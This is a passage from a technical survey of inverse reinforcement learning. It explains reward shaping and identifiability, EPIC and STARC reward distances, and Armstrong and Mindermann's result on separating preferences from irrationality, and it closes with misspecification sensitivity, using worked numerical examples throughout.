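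r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + βΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When we add up the discounted rewards along a sequence, every potential except the starting state's is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This requires the final state, if there is one, to have a potential of zero. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. In the table, the park has a potential of −2 and everything else has 0. The reward for the bus ride becomes 1 − 2 = −1, and the reward for time in the park becomes 0 + 2 = 2.

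Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. The example seems to contradict this because the second row of the table gives the bus a fixed reward of −1 wherever it goes, whereas the potential in the shaping formula depends on where the ride ends. After the swap, the formula would give 1 for the bus ride to the market and −2 for the tram ride to the park, so she would still prefer the bus. Most methods estimate one number for each action in each state, so they do not separate the ride's reward from its destination's. The resulting error appears only when the destination changes.

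### How many reward functions fit

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward function that fits a regularised decision-maker with an entropy cost. The logit rule says that σ log P(a | s) is Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting the definition of Q and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = σ log P(a | s) + V(s) − β × Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The choices determine P but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that, for any function v, the analyst can construct a reward function that leads to exactly the observed behaviour and has v as its true value function. The soft Bellman equation implies that the largest value of v minus the true value function is at most β times itself, and the smallest is at least β times itself. Because β < 1, both are zero, so the two functions are equal.

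Setting v to zero gives the formula of Jeon and colleagues, who left open whether shaping produces all the other solutions. It does for the entropy cost in a fixed environment, if the analyst averages the shaping term over the possible next states.

Choice data leave one number per state undetermined. Rust's bus engine problem, with 20 mileage levels and two actions, has 40 unknown rewards but only 20 independent choice probabilities, so 20 numbers remain undetermined.

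### Information that settles the rest

The remedies add either data or assumptions:

| What the analyst adds | Main conditions | What stays open, for a known σ |
|---|---|---|
| An action of known reward | He knows its reward in every state | Nothing |
| A second environment | Same rewards, and sufficiently different transitions or discounting | A constant |
| A known ending | Same rewards at every step, known final values, varied enough paths | A constant |
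| Rewards that depend only on the state | Actions lead to enough different states | A constant |

The action of known reward is the anchor action that GLADIUS requires. If a₀ is the anchor, the formula becomes

v(s) = r(s, a₀) − σ log P(a₀ | s) + β × Σ p(s′ | s, a₀) v(s′)

Each state gives one linear equation, and when β is below 1 the equations have exactly one solution. Once the analyst has v, he can calculate every other reward. But he has to know the anchor's reward, and if he assumes a value instead, his conclusion can depend on that assumption. In the bus example, the park offers only one action, so the anchor there is spending time in the park. If the analyst sets the reward for that to zero for convenience, he will conclude that she likes the bus.

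Observing her both before and after the routes change is more informative. Before the change, the log odds of her taking the bus are the difference in utility between the rides plus the difference in utility between the places. After the change, they are the first difference minus the second. If she takes the bus 73 percent of the time in both periods, the log odds are about 1 in each, so the rides differ in utility by about 1 and the places have equal utility.

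Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough in general, provided they are "value-distinguishing". Write p̃ and β̃ for the transitions and discount factor in the second environment. The condition is that if

w(s) − β × Σ p(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − β̃ × Σ p̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

holds for every state and action, then at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts this in terms of shaping. Identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true rewards into the same new rewards. The bus example is a mild case of this, even after the swap. The analyst could add 1 to both rides and take 1 off both places, and the mistake would matter only if she could ride without stopping anywhere.

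Environments that differ only slightly technically satisfy the condition but give poor estimates. Suppose that, instead of swapping routes, the operator sends one bus in ten to the market, and she can't tell which ones. The log odds change by only a tenth of the difference in utility between the places. With 400 observed trips in each period, the standard error of that difference is about 1.6, so the analyst couldn't tell a park worth 0 from one worth 2. With the full swap, the standard error would be 0.08.

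The data may also come from two people instead of one person observed twice, as in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The two must then have the same reward function, which is more plausible for robots than for commuters. With three or more actions, the data can contradict this assumption, because there are more equations than unknowns, so there may be no solution.

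Amin and Singh have a related result for ideal decision-makers. Cao and colleagues report that an analyst who can choose suitable environments can determine, up to scale and level, rewards that depend only on the state.

A sequence of decisions that ends can replace a second environment, because the same choice has different consequences near the end. This is why the bus company manager's records gave a single answer, −2.89 for an engine and −1.79 for a month of repairs. That answer depends on assuming that his costs were the same in both months and that a new engine added nothing to the price when he sold the bus. If it added 1, the same choices would imply −3.89 for the engine, because they determine only its cost minus what he gets back. Cao and colleagues therefore require the final values to be known.

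### Rewards that depend only on the state

The man in the corridor always went right, and the analyst couldn't tell whether he liked room C or was avoiding smoke in room A. Suppose that he instead follows the logit rule, with σ at 1 and β at 0.5, and that his rewards depend only on the room. His mistakes now separate the two explanations:

| | Goes right in A | Goes right in B | Goes right in C |
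|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 in room C | 54% | 67% | 63% |
| Reward of −1 in room A | 63% | 66% | 53% |

If he is avoiding the smoke, he is careful in A and B but hardly minds which way he goes in C. We can also use the table to check the assumption that reward depends only on the room. If the log odds of going right in B don't equal the sum of the log odds in A and C, no such reward function fits.

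Cao and colleagues call two states linked if some state has actions that could lead to each of them. States connected by a chain of such links also count as linked. If transitions are deterministic, the data determine a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. If transitions are random, there must also be enough actions with different effects. In the corridor, room A leads to A or B, and room B leads to A or C, so all three rooms are linked.

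The condition fails for a nurse whose night shifts and days at home alternate whatever she does. Adding 1 to the utility of every night and subtracting 1/β from that of every day would leave her choices unchanged. Fu and colleagues gave a similar result for their adversarial method, but Cao and colleagues point out that the earlier paper did not state precisely what the result requires of the actions. On some readings, Fu and colleagues' conditions would hold even for someone with only one action, whose behaviour reveals nothing about their utility.

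### Choices between varied risks

An analyst who knows the rewards, for instance because they are sums of money, may still not know how the person values the total. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) studies this case. The decision-maker maximises the expected value of U(total reward), where U increases with the total and is concave if she dislikes risk. If nothing happens by chance, she chooses the largest total whatever the shape of U.

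Risky choices reveal more about her utilities. Suppose she can have 50 euros for certain or a gamble that pays 150 euros with probability p and nothing otherwise, and fix the scale by setting U(0) to 0 and U(150) to 1. If she declines the gamble at p = 0.4 and accepts it at p = 0.5, then U(50) lies between 0.4 and 0.5. Offers between those probabilities narrow the range further, but the analyst needs offers that involve 100 euros to learn U(100).

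Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can both fit the behaviour seen in one environment but share no best policy in another. They also prove that, with at least three states, two actions and two steps, U is unique if the analyst sees all the best deterministic policies for every possible set of transitions and rewards. Nobody could collect such data, so in practice the theorem is a reason to vary the risks as much as possible. In addition, they asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a small decision problem with money at stake. Ten gave answers that depended on how much they had already won, which ordinary IRL cannot represent unless the state includes past winnings.

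### Working with the whole feasible set

An analyst who can't get more information can keep the feasible set, which is every reward function that fits the data. He may still have to make a single decision, such as which ride to book for the woman after the routes have changed.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) divides existing methods into three groups. Best-case methods use any reward function in the set as if it were the true one. Worst-case methods choose the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest. This policy can be overcautious and hard to compute. Average-case methods minimise the expected loss under a prior over the reward functions.

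In the bus example, suppose that each reward lies between −1 and 1 and that she always takes the better trip. Either ride could then be worse than the other by as much as 4, so comparing their worst cases doesn't favour either. A uniform prior doesn't help, because it attributes her trips equally to the ride and the park.

Lazzati and Metelli object to the uniform prior because it makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has seen a choice. For example, if the park offers two activities and the market only one, and each activity is equally likely to be worth anything from −1 to 1, the best activity is in the park two times out of three. They propose a prior that makes every deterministic policy equally likely. The uniform prior isn't obviously wrong here, though, since a place with more to do is probably more likely to have someone's favourite activity.

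Ramachandran and Amir showed that minimising the expected loss only requires planning with the average reward function. Lazzati and Metelli call this average the centroid and give simple formulas for it. For an ideal decision-maker, the centroid is 1 for the action she took in each state she visited and 0 for the others. For the soft model, it is log P(a | s), up to a scale factor. This is again Jeon and colleagues' formula, because the values v in Cao and colleagues' formula average to zero.

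An analyst who uses the centroid would therefore book the bus. Under the proposed prior, each state's value is as likely to be negative as positive whatever the person does, so a thousand visits to the park are no evidence that she likes it. Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency. When the researchers reversed the effect of the arrow keys in a grid, the centroid still favoured repeating the demonstrator's key presses in the squares the demonstrator had visited. Repeating the presses makes sense if people value the actions themselves rather than where those actions take them.

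Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extend feasible sets to groups of people who all fall short of the best policy. Imagine two drivers who each know a shortcut that the other doesn't. If the analyst required both to be optimal, only reward functions under which the shortcuts don't matter would survive. Kim and colleagues instead declare a maximum shortfall ε for each person and keep the reward functions that satisfy

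(best possible total) − (person's total) ≤ ε

for everyone. They express these conditions as linear constraints, so each new person can only shrink the set. They also prove that the set can come close to the one that an optimal person would have given, either because some mixture of the demonstrators is nearly optimal or because together they cover enough of the problem.

Their first test used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew about only one portal. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the estimated rewards. With 20 demonstrators instead of one, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while for maximum entropy IRL it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second test, five demonstrators solved arithmetic problems by calling software tools, and each knew how to use one of the five tools. A small language model trained on the responses of all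 five ranked a fully correct response above a nearly correct one 75 percent of the time. Averaged over groups of one to five demonstrators, the figure was 70 percent, against 32 percent with maximum entropy IRL. A constant reward would have scored 50 percent. Maximum entropy IRL did worse because it fitted the pooled data, in which most tool calls were wrong.

These are large improvements, but the method depends on the declared shortfalls. Setting ε too low may exclude the true rewards, and setting it too high excludes very little. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with mild values and tightening them while watching performance on validation data. To choose within the set, they pick the rewards that most favour the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy. Like Ng and Russell's margin, this rule is an additional assumption.

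### Predictions that survive

An analyst can sometimes make a reliable prediction without knowing which reward function is true. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) distinguishes whether data determine a prediction from whether they determine the underlying parameters. It lists Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues among the economists who have studied the first question for sequences of decisions.

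The formula of Cao and colleagues shows which predictions are safe. All the reward functions that fit differ only by shaping. If a change adds known amounts to some rewards and leaves the transitions and the discount factor alone, they still differ only by shaping, so they all predict the same new behaviour. Taking away an option is safe for the same reason. Here is how often the woman would take the bus after several changes:

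| Change | If she likes the ride | If she likes the park |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
| The bus fare rises by an amount worth 0.5 to her | 62% | 62% |
| Bus rides take twice as long, which doubles their reward | 88% | 50% |
| The bus and the tram swap routes | 73% | 5% |

Doubling the ride's reward is unsafe because the size of the change depends on the unknown reward. For the Danish car tax that Rawat and Rust discuss, an analyst who knows how much buyers mind paying could predict how a tax of a given size would affect an individual buyer. To predict the effect of new cars lasting longer, which changes the transitions, the analyst would also need to know how much of a car's appeal comes from buying it and how much from owning it.

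### Measuring the distance between reward functions

In simulations, researchers know the true rewards and can compare them with an estimate. Comparing the numbers directly would count harmless differences as errors. Gleave and colleagues therefore developed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). The first step puts each reward function into a standard form:

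C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + expected value of [ βr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − βr(S, A, S′) ]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. Shaping r adds potentials to the first term, and the expected value subtracts them again. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms, which ignores level and scale, and converts it into a distance:

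distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for a correlation of 1, about 0.22 for a correlation of 0.9, and 1 for a correlation of −1. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that EPIC is a pseudometric, which means two different functions can have a distance of zero. Gleave and colleagues found that the EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true reward predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would perform, even in unseen environments.

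The EPIC distance between the two rows of the bus table is 0.87, if we treat the end of the trip as a fourth state and weight all states and two actions in each equally. The distance is this large even though both rows lead to the same behaviour, because EPIC also compares rewards for transitions that never happen, such as a bus ride that ends at the market. This is useful to someone who expects the routes to change. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be inaccurate for transitions unlike those in its training data.

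Impossible transitions can also hide a disagreement. Suppose one reward function gives the bus ride 1 and another gives it −1, but both give 1,000 for a bus ride that ends at the market, which is impossible on the current routes. Their correlation is almost perfect and their EPIC distance is close to 0, yet the bus is the better choice under the first and the tram is better under the second. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC is sound, which means a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss compared with the range of possible results. Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on the loss, but it grows with the size of the rewards, so the 1,000 makes it useless here.

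The alternative distances in *STARC* standardise rewards using the environment's actual transitions. They would give the two rows of the bus table a distance of 0, which is correct until the routes change. Before choosing a distance, a researcher therefore has to decide whether the reward function is for one environment or for many.

### Testing a reward function under changed conditions

Another way to test a learned reward is to change the environment, train a new policy on that reward, and score the policy by the true reward. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives Fu and colleagues' formal standard, under which a learned reward is "disentangled" for a set of environments if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward in every one.

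The adversarial method of Fu and colleagues, from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), aims at this by learning two functions, a reward g and a potential h. The classifier that compares the person's actions with the model's uses the sum

g + βh(s′) − h(s)

so h can absorb the shaping, and the researchers keep only g. They tried versions in which g depended on the state alone and versions in which it also depended on the action.

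One of their tests used a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. The method learned a reward from demonstrations of a healthy ant running forward. The researchers then disabled two of the ant's legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which repeats the test with the front two legs disabled, notes that the crippled ant cannot move sideways and has to find a new gait. In a second test, the researchers moved the wall of a maze to block the old route.

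Copying the old policy failed in both tests, with scores of −58.8 for the ant and −29.9 for the maze. The agent consistently reached the goal in the changed maze only with the adversarial method and a state-only reward. Rewards that also depended on the action encouraged the agent to take the blocked path. The state-only reward also made the disabled ant move forward.

There is some doubt about how well the adversarial method does on the ant, because *f-IRL* (2020) reports that an attempt to repeat this test could not match the published performance. The *f-IRL* method did transfer to the disabled ant, which learned to crawl forward using its two disabled legs as supports.

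A state-only reward was also a natural choice for these tasks, where success means reaching a goal or moving forward. It would be the wrong choice for the woman if she likes the bus ride. The analyst would attribute her choice entirely to the park and predict that, if the tram went there instead, she would take the tram 73 percent of the time. She would actually stay on the bus 73 percent of the time.

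With real people there is no true reward function to compare the learned one with, so the analyst has to test predictions against what people do after their circumstances change. A failed prediction could mean that the learned reward function is wrong, but it could also mean that the decision model is wrong. All of these identifiability results assume that the decision model is correct.

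## Separating preferences from mistakes and false beliefs

Suppose a doctor treats every patient whose probability of disease is above 1/6 and waits with everyone else. An analyst would normally conclude that she considers a missed disease five times as bad as needless treatment. But two stranger explanations fit her decisions just as well:

| Doctor | Utility of a missed disease | Utility of needless treatment | How she decides |
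|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | −50 | −10 | Picks the highest expected utility |
| Anti-rational | 50 | 10 | Picks the lowest expected utility |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Treats above 1/6 out of habit |

Correct decisions are worth 0 in every row. The anti-rational doctor wants her patients to come to harm but is very bad at choosing actions that would harm them. The indifferent doctor follows a rule she learned at medical school. All three doctors make the same decision about every possible patient, but helping the anti-rational doctor get what she wants would mean withholding treatment from the sick.

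### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the rational explanation isn't simpler than the alternatives, or at least not by enough to matter.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into a policy. The pair fits if p(R) is the observed policy. Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because p can ignore R and always produce the observed policy. More data can't help, since they already assume that the analyst knows what the person would do in every situation. This makes the problem worse than the ambiguity from reward shaping, which an analyst can often resolve by watching the person in a second environment.

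Simplicity needs a definition, and they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Write K for this length. The proof then has two steps:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can get the policy by applying p to R. This takes only a few extra instructions, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build a degenerate pair from it, again with a few instructions. One such pair combines a fixed habit with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that maximises immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. Reversing both the planner and the reward in that pair gives one more.

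Together, the steps imply that

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(any pair that fits) + c

where c is the length of the extra instructions. The true pair is one of the pairs that fit, so it can't be simpler than the degenerate ones by more than c. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that reversing both parts of any pair, from (p, R) to (−p, −R), changes its complexity by at most c. A prior that favours simple explanations therefore gives little or no protection against getting someone's values exactly backwards.

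The difference in complexity between the explanations depends on c. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a 10-bit difference would make the simpler explanation 1,024 times as probable. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which c is small, and acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable. In a contrived language, the true pair could have the shortest program.

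This is a gap in the proof, but it doesn't help much with the doctor. The rational doctor maximises the expected value of −50 and −10, while the anti-rational doctor minimises the expected value of 50 and 10. A computer would do the same arithmetic for both. Whether the 50 stands for a harm or a benefit depends on the doctor, and we can't determine it from the length of the program.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the true pair is usually more complex than the degenerate ones, because it also has to specify which behaviour is mistaken. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair for those people would have to specify how much of each price was due to bias. The conjecture seems plausible, but they argue for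 it only informally, and nobody could prove it without defining the true pair.

The paper also argues that measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Choosing the simplest reward function gives the habit with zero reward, and choosing the simplest planner gives the one that only maximises immediate reward.

### Three ways out

People judge each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. In a study by Jern and colleagues, students had no trouble ranking choices between bags of sweets. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour, for example that others are roughly competent at getting what they want. They call these normative assumptions and suggest giving a small set of them to the learning algorithm.

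The assumption that people are not anti-rational is easy to add to an algorithm, and it rules out the doctor who wants to do harm. Agreeing on smaller matters is harder. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles. Some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because the order of the questions can change the answers.

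Evidence about how someone reached a decision may help us separate their preferences from their beliefs when the decision alone does not. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a very strong hand, and calls his bet. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have guessed from his confidence that his hand is even stronger. The two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. We would need to know what the program's variables stand for, which is much harder to find out for a brain.

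The third approach uses what psychologists already know about mistakes. Sometimes a known bias even makes preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone near a hole, with two rewards to choose between. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so her choice doesn't show which she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An observer who knows she is an optimist can therefore learn more from her than from the rational person. Similarly, Laidlaw and Russell could recover an emergency doctor's threshold exactly if they knew which measurements she ignored.

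None of this refutes the theorem, which applies to an analyst who assumes nothing about planners. Real analysts make assumptions, so the practical question is how well particular ones work.

### Temptation and ignorance

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer utilities and mistakes together. The people in their model may have false beliefs and may discount hyperbolically, which means dividing the utility of anything d steps away by 1 + kd. If k is 1 and each step is a day, such a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 (3.4 against 3.2).

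Their main example is a woman choosing where to eat. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 to her when she eats it and −6 one step later, while a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 2 and then 8. The café is two steps beyond the doughnut shop. In total the café is worth 10 and the doughnut 4, but here is how she values them as she walks:

| Steps to the doughnut shop | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 1.14 |
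| 2 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| 0 | 7.00 | 2.67 |

If she is naive, she doesn't foresee this change of mind, so she sets off for the café and ends up with a doughnut. If she is sophisticated, she foresees it and takes a detour to avoid the shop. A detour that adds two steps reduces the café's value at the start to 0.93, which is still more than the doughnut's.

An analyst who assumed she was rational apart from random noise would see the doughnut, infer that she prefers doughnuts, and have to attribute her odd route to noise. Evans and colleagues instead start with a uniform prior over her utilities, her beliefs, k, the amount of noise and whether she is naive or sophisticated. They then use Bayes' rule to find which combinations best explain her route.

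In one test, the woman went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, taking the long way round. The model gave a 59 percent probability that she preferred the café. This figure rose when Evans and colleagues gave high noise a lower prior probability, so it partly reflects how erratic they expected her to be. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

They then asked 50 people, and 54 percent said she preferred the café. With a reported margin of error of 7 percentage points, that is compatible with an even split. The result is decent evidence that people don't simply count visits, but weak evidence that most people would conclude she prefers the café.

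In another experiment, 120 people first saw her go to the café twice, and then rated explanations for a later walk. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which she gave in to temptation or avoided it. But when new participants saw one walk with no background and wrote their own explanations, they mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. For example, she might not have known about a nearer doughnut shop, or might have been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. The three most likely kinds of explanation for each walk were the same for the model and the participants.

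These experiments show that the model's inferences are somewhat like people's, but not that they are correct, because the woman was fictional and had no real preferences to check them against. Participants who thought that everyone secretly wants to eat more vegetables would have given much the same answers. Evans and colleagues call for better standards than human judgement.

### Learning the mistakes from data

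People probably have biases that no analyst would think to include. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) therefore tried to learn the planner, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy.

They tried two ways to get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result. In the first, the algorithm learned the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then inferred the rewards for another 1,000. The second used no known rewards. The algorithm started with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations. Both methods assume that a person makes the same kinds of mistake in every task.

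The demonstrators were simulated agents on 14 × 14 grids. One was optimal. The others were naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted agent, and two that were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Shah and colleagues tested each with and without random noise. The score is how much reward someone would earn by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. These are averages over the six agents of each kind:

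| Method | Agents without noise | Agents with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal choice | 87 | 47 |
| Network, assumes noisy choice | 75 | 85 |
| Network, learns planner with known rewards | 87 | 92 |
| Network, learns planner without known rewards | 87 | 86 |
| Exact planner, built for optimal agents | 96 | 48 |

Learning the planner without known rewards did about as well as whichever standard assumption suited the agents. This is useful to an analyst who doesn't know how noisy people are, but it doesn't show that the network learned much about their biases. Known rewards helped more, especially with the noisy hyperbolic discounters, for whom the network scored about 99, compared with 74 to 77 for one that assumed only noise.

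Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning a planner is much smaller than the loss from planning inaccurately with a network. The table supports this for agents without noise, where an exact planner with a slightly wrong model did best. With noisy agents, however, that planner did far worse than either learned one.

In an appendix, they report that when the algorithm learned the planner and rewards together without starting from an optimal planner, its inferred rewards earned only 3 percent of the maximum, yet it was the best at predicting behaviour. For the optimal agent, it predicted 72 percent of actions in new grids, compared with 64 percent for the version that started from an optimal planner and 26 percent for the exact planner, whose inferred rewards earned 98 percent of the maximum. Actions in these grids are hard to predict because several are often equally good. Even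 so, an analyst who chose the method with the best predictions would have ended up with nearly worthless rewards, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead us to expect.

### People with different beliefs

False beliefs are easier to separate from preferences if the analyst can choose what to ask. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) studies people who compare short clips of behaviour, such as a few moves by a robot.

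Suppose the robot has to reach a treasure worth 10 points and loses 1 point for each step. The treasure is at the right-hand end of a row of seven squares, and the robot starts on the second square from the left. Clip A shows it moving one step left, to the end of the row, and clip B shows it moving two steps right. Ann knows the row ends there, but Ben believes that a robot stepping off the left-hand end reappears at the treasure.

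| | Reward in clip A | Expected afterwards | Reward in clip B | Expected afterwards | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −1 | 4 | −2 | 7 | B |
| Ben | −1 | 9 | −2 | 7 | A |

Ann and Ben want the same thing but choose differently. If an analyst assumes that they count only the rewards within each clip, he can't explain Ann's choice, because clip B has the lower total reward. If he assumes that they judge each move by its true long-run value, he will explain Ben's choice by wrongly inferring a reward at the left-hand edge.

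Marklund and Van Roy instead score each clip by

rewards within the clip + V(final state)

where V is the future reward that the person expects, correctly or not. The analyst estimates the rewards and V together. Ben's mistake then shows up as a high V at the edge, and his rewards come out the same as Ann's. Marklund and Van Roy prove that under two axioms, beliefs can change the estimated rewards only by a constant, which doesn't affect what the person wants.

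The analyst also has to show clips with different starting points. If every clip starts in the same place, he can shape the rewards and adjust V to compensate without changing any choice. The proof also requires that people expect the effects of a clip to wear off eventually. This assumption is reasonable for a robot that can always walk back, but not for a doctor comparing treatments when one might kill the patient.

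### People who are still learning

Someone may also choose badly because she doesn't yet know what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. The analyst sees what she watches but not how much she enjoys it.

What the analyst can learn depends on how she behaves once she knows her tastes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. The analyst can then predict her favourite by copying her latest choice. If the best and worst films differ by 1 unit of enjoyment, the total enjoyment lost by copying her is at most 1 unit more than she loses herself. But he can't reliably learn how much she likes anything else. If she ends up watching only thrillers, he can't tell whether she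 finds comedies nearly as good or unbearable.

If her choices instead settle into the logit rule, she never stops watching comedies, and how often she picks one shows how strongly she prefers thrillers. Suppose σ is 1 and thrillers are worth 1 more than comedies, so that she eventually picks a comedy 27 percent of the time. For her first 100 films, though, she can't tell which she prefers and picks each half the time. An analyst who uses her average choices would estimate the difference at 0 after 100 films, 0.89 after 1,000 and 0.99 after 10,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this kind of averaging works as long as her own estimates converge fast enough. Few people watch 10,000 films, so it would be better to ignore her early choices.

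This result depends on the noise never going away. A person who became more decisive as she learned would look as though her preferences were getting stronger.

### How wrong the decision model can be

Every model so far is wrong about real people to some degree. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors each standard decision model can tolerate with unlimited data. They ask whether the inferred rewards have the same best policies as the true ones and, as a stricter test, whether both sets of rewards rank all policies in the same order.

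| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Exact maximisation | None | None; the ranking is unknown even if the model is right |
| Logit rule applied to the ordinary Q | Any, if the best action is still the most likely and every action is possible | A wrong noise scale |
| Soft model (maximum causal entropy) | A wrong noise scale, and some others that are hard to describe | A wrong noise scale |

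A wrong noise scale is harmless because it only rescales the rewards. The logit rule's tolerance in the middle column is more impressive, and is a good reason to prefer it to exact maximisation. But that tolerance applies to people who usually do what is best for them. The naive woman outside the doughnut shop usually doesn't, so an analyst using the logit rule will get her preferences wrong however many of her walks they observe.

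None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. One might hope that a small error in the discount factor would lead only to a small error in the rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that there is no such guarantee. To see why, take the woman who chooses between a bus to the park and a tram to the market, and set the rewards for the tram and the market to zero. Suppose her choices show that the bus trip is worth 1. Her true β is 0.90, but the analyst assumes 0.91. Both of these reward functions then fit:

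| Bus ride | Time in the park | Value of the trip if β is 0.91 | Value of the trip if β is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.82 | 2 | 1 | 0.98 |
| −909 | 1,000 | 1 | −9 |

The rows differ only by reward shaping, which has no effect on behaviour when β is 0.91. But at the true β, the second row implies that she should take the tram. The same construction works however close the two discount factors are, if the rewards are large enough. Skalse and Abate measure the error with a STARC distance, which ignores shaping and scale and runs from 0 to 1. They show that this distance can reach at least 0.5, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.5 or less between the standardised rewards. Small errors in the transition probabilities can also produce a distance of at least 0.5.

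These are worst cases, and this one requires a bus ride so terrible that only a spectacular park could make up for it. Penalising large utilities would select the first row, where the error is tiny. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might help, but point out that the restriction mustn't exclude the true rewards. That is a serious concern for decisions such as having surgery or training for a career, in which people do put up with a lot now for large benefits later. Estimates of how much people discount the future also vary widely, so an analyst may be wrong by far more than 0.01. Whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounting is an open question.

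Another of their theorems shows that, under any decision model in which choices vary smoothly with rewards, a tiny error in the observed policy can make the inferred rewards the exact opposite of the true ones. For example, someone who prefers A by 0.01σ picks it 50.25 percent of the time, while someone who prefers B by the same amount picks A 49.75 percent of the time, so an analyst could easily confuse the two. The STARC distance between the two people's rewards is 1, the maximum, because it ignores how weak the preferences are. But the result is less alarming than it sounds, because either person would lose very little by getting the wrong option.

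### Fitting several decision models

Since no single decision model is safe, an analyst can fit several and see which conclusions survive:

1. List the decision models that could plausibly describe this person, with a reason for each.
2. Estimate the utilities under each model, using the same data and the same penalty.
3. Drop any model that clearly fails to predict new decisions, but don't rank the rest by how well they predict.
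4. Compare ratios of utilities, since the models may use different scales.
5. Report the conclusions on which the remaining models agree, and say which assumption is behind each disagreement.

Take the doctor who treated two of ten patients at p = 0.1 and eight of ten at p = 0.3. Each of these models matches both frequencies exactly:

| Decision model | Her treatment threshold, if she knew the true risk | How much worse a missed disease is than needless treatment |
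|---|---|---|
| Logit rule, accurate beliefs | 0.20 | 4 times |
| Logit rule, overestimates every risk by 0.05 | 0.25 | 3 times |
| Logit rule, believes every risk is half what it is | 0.10 | 9 times |
| Accurate beliefs, but would treat 80 percent of patients by default | 0.30 | 2.3 times |

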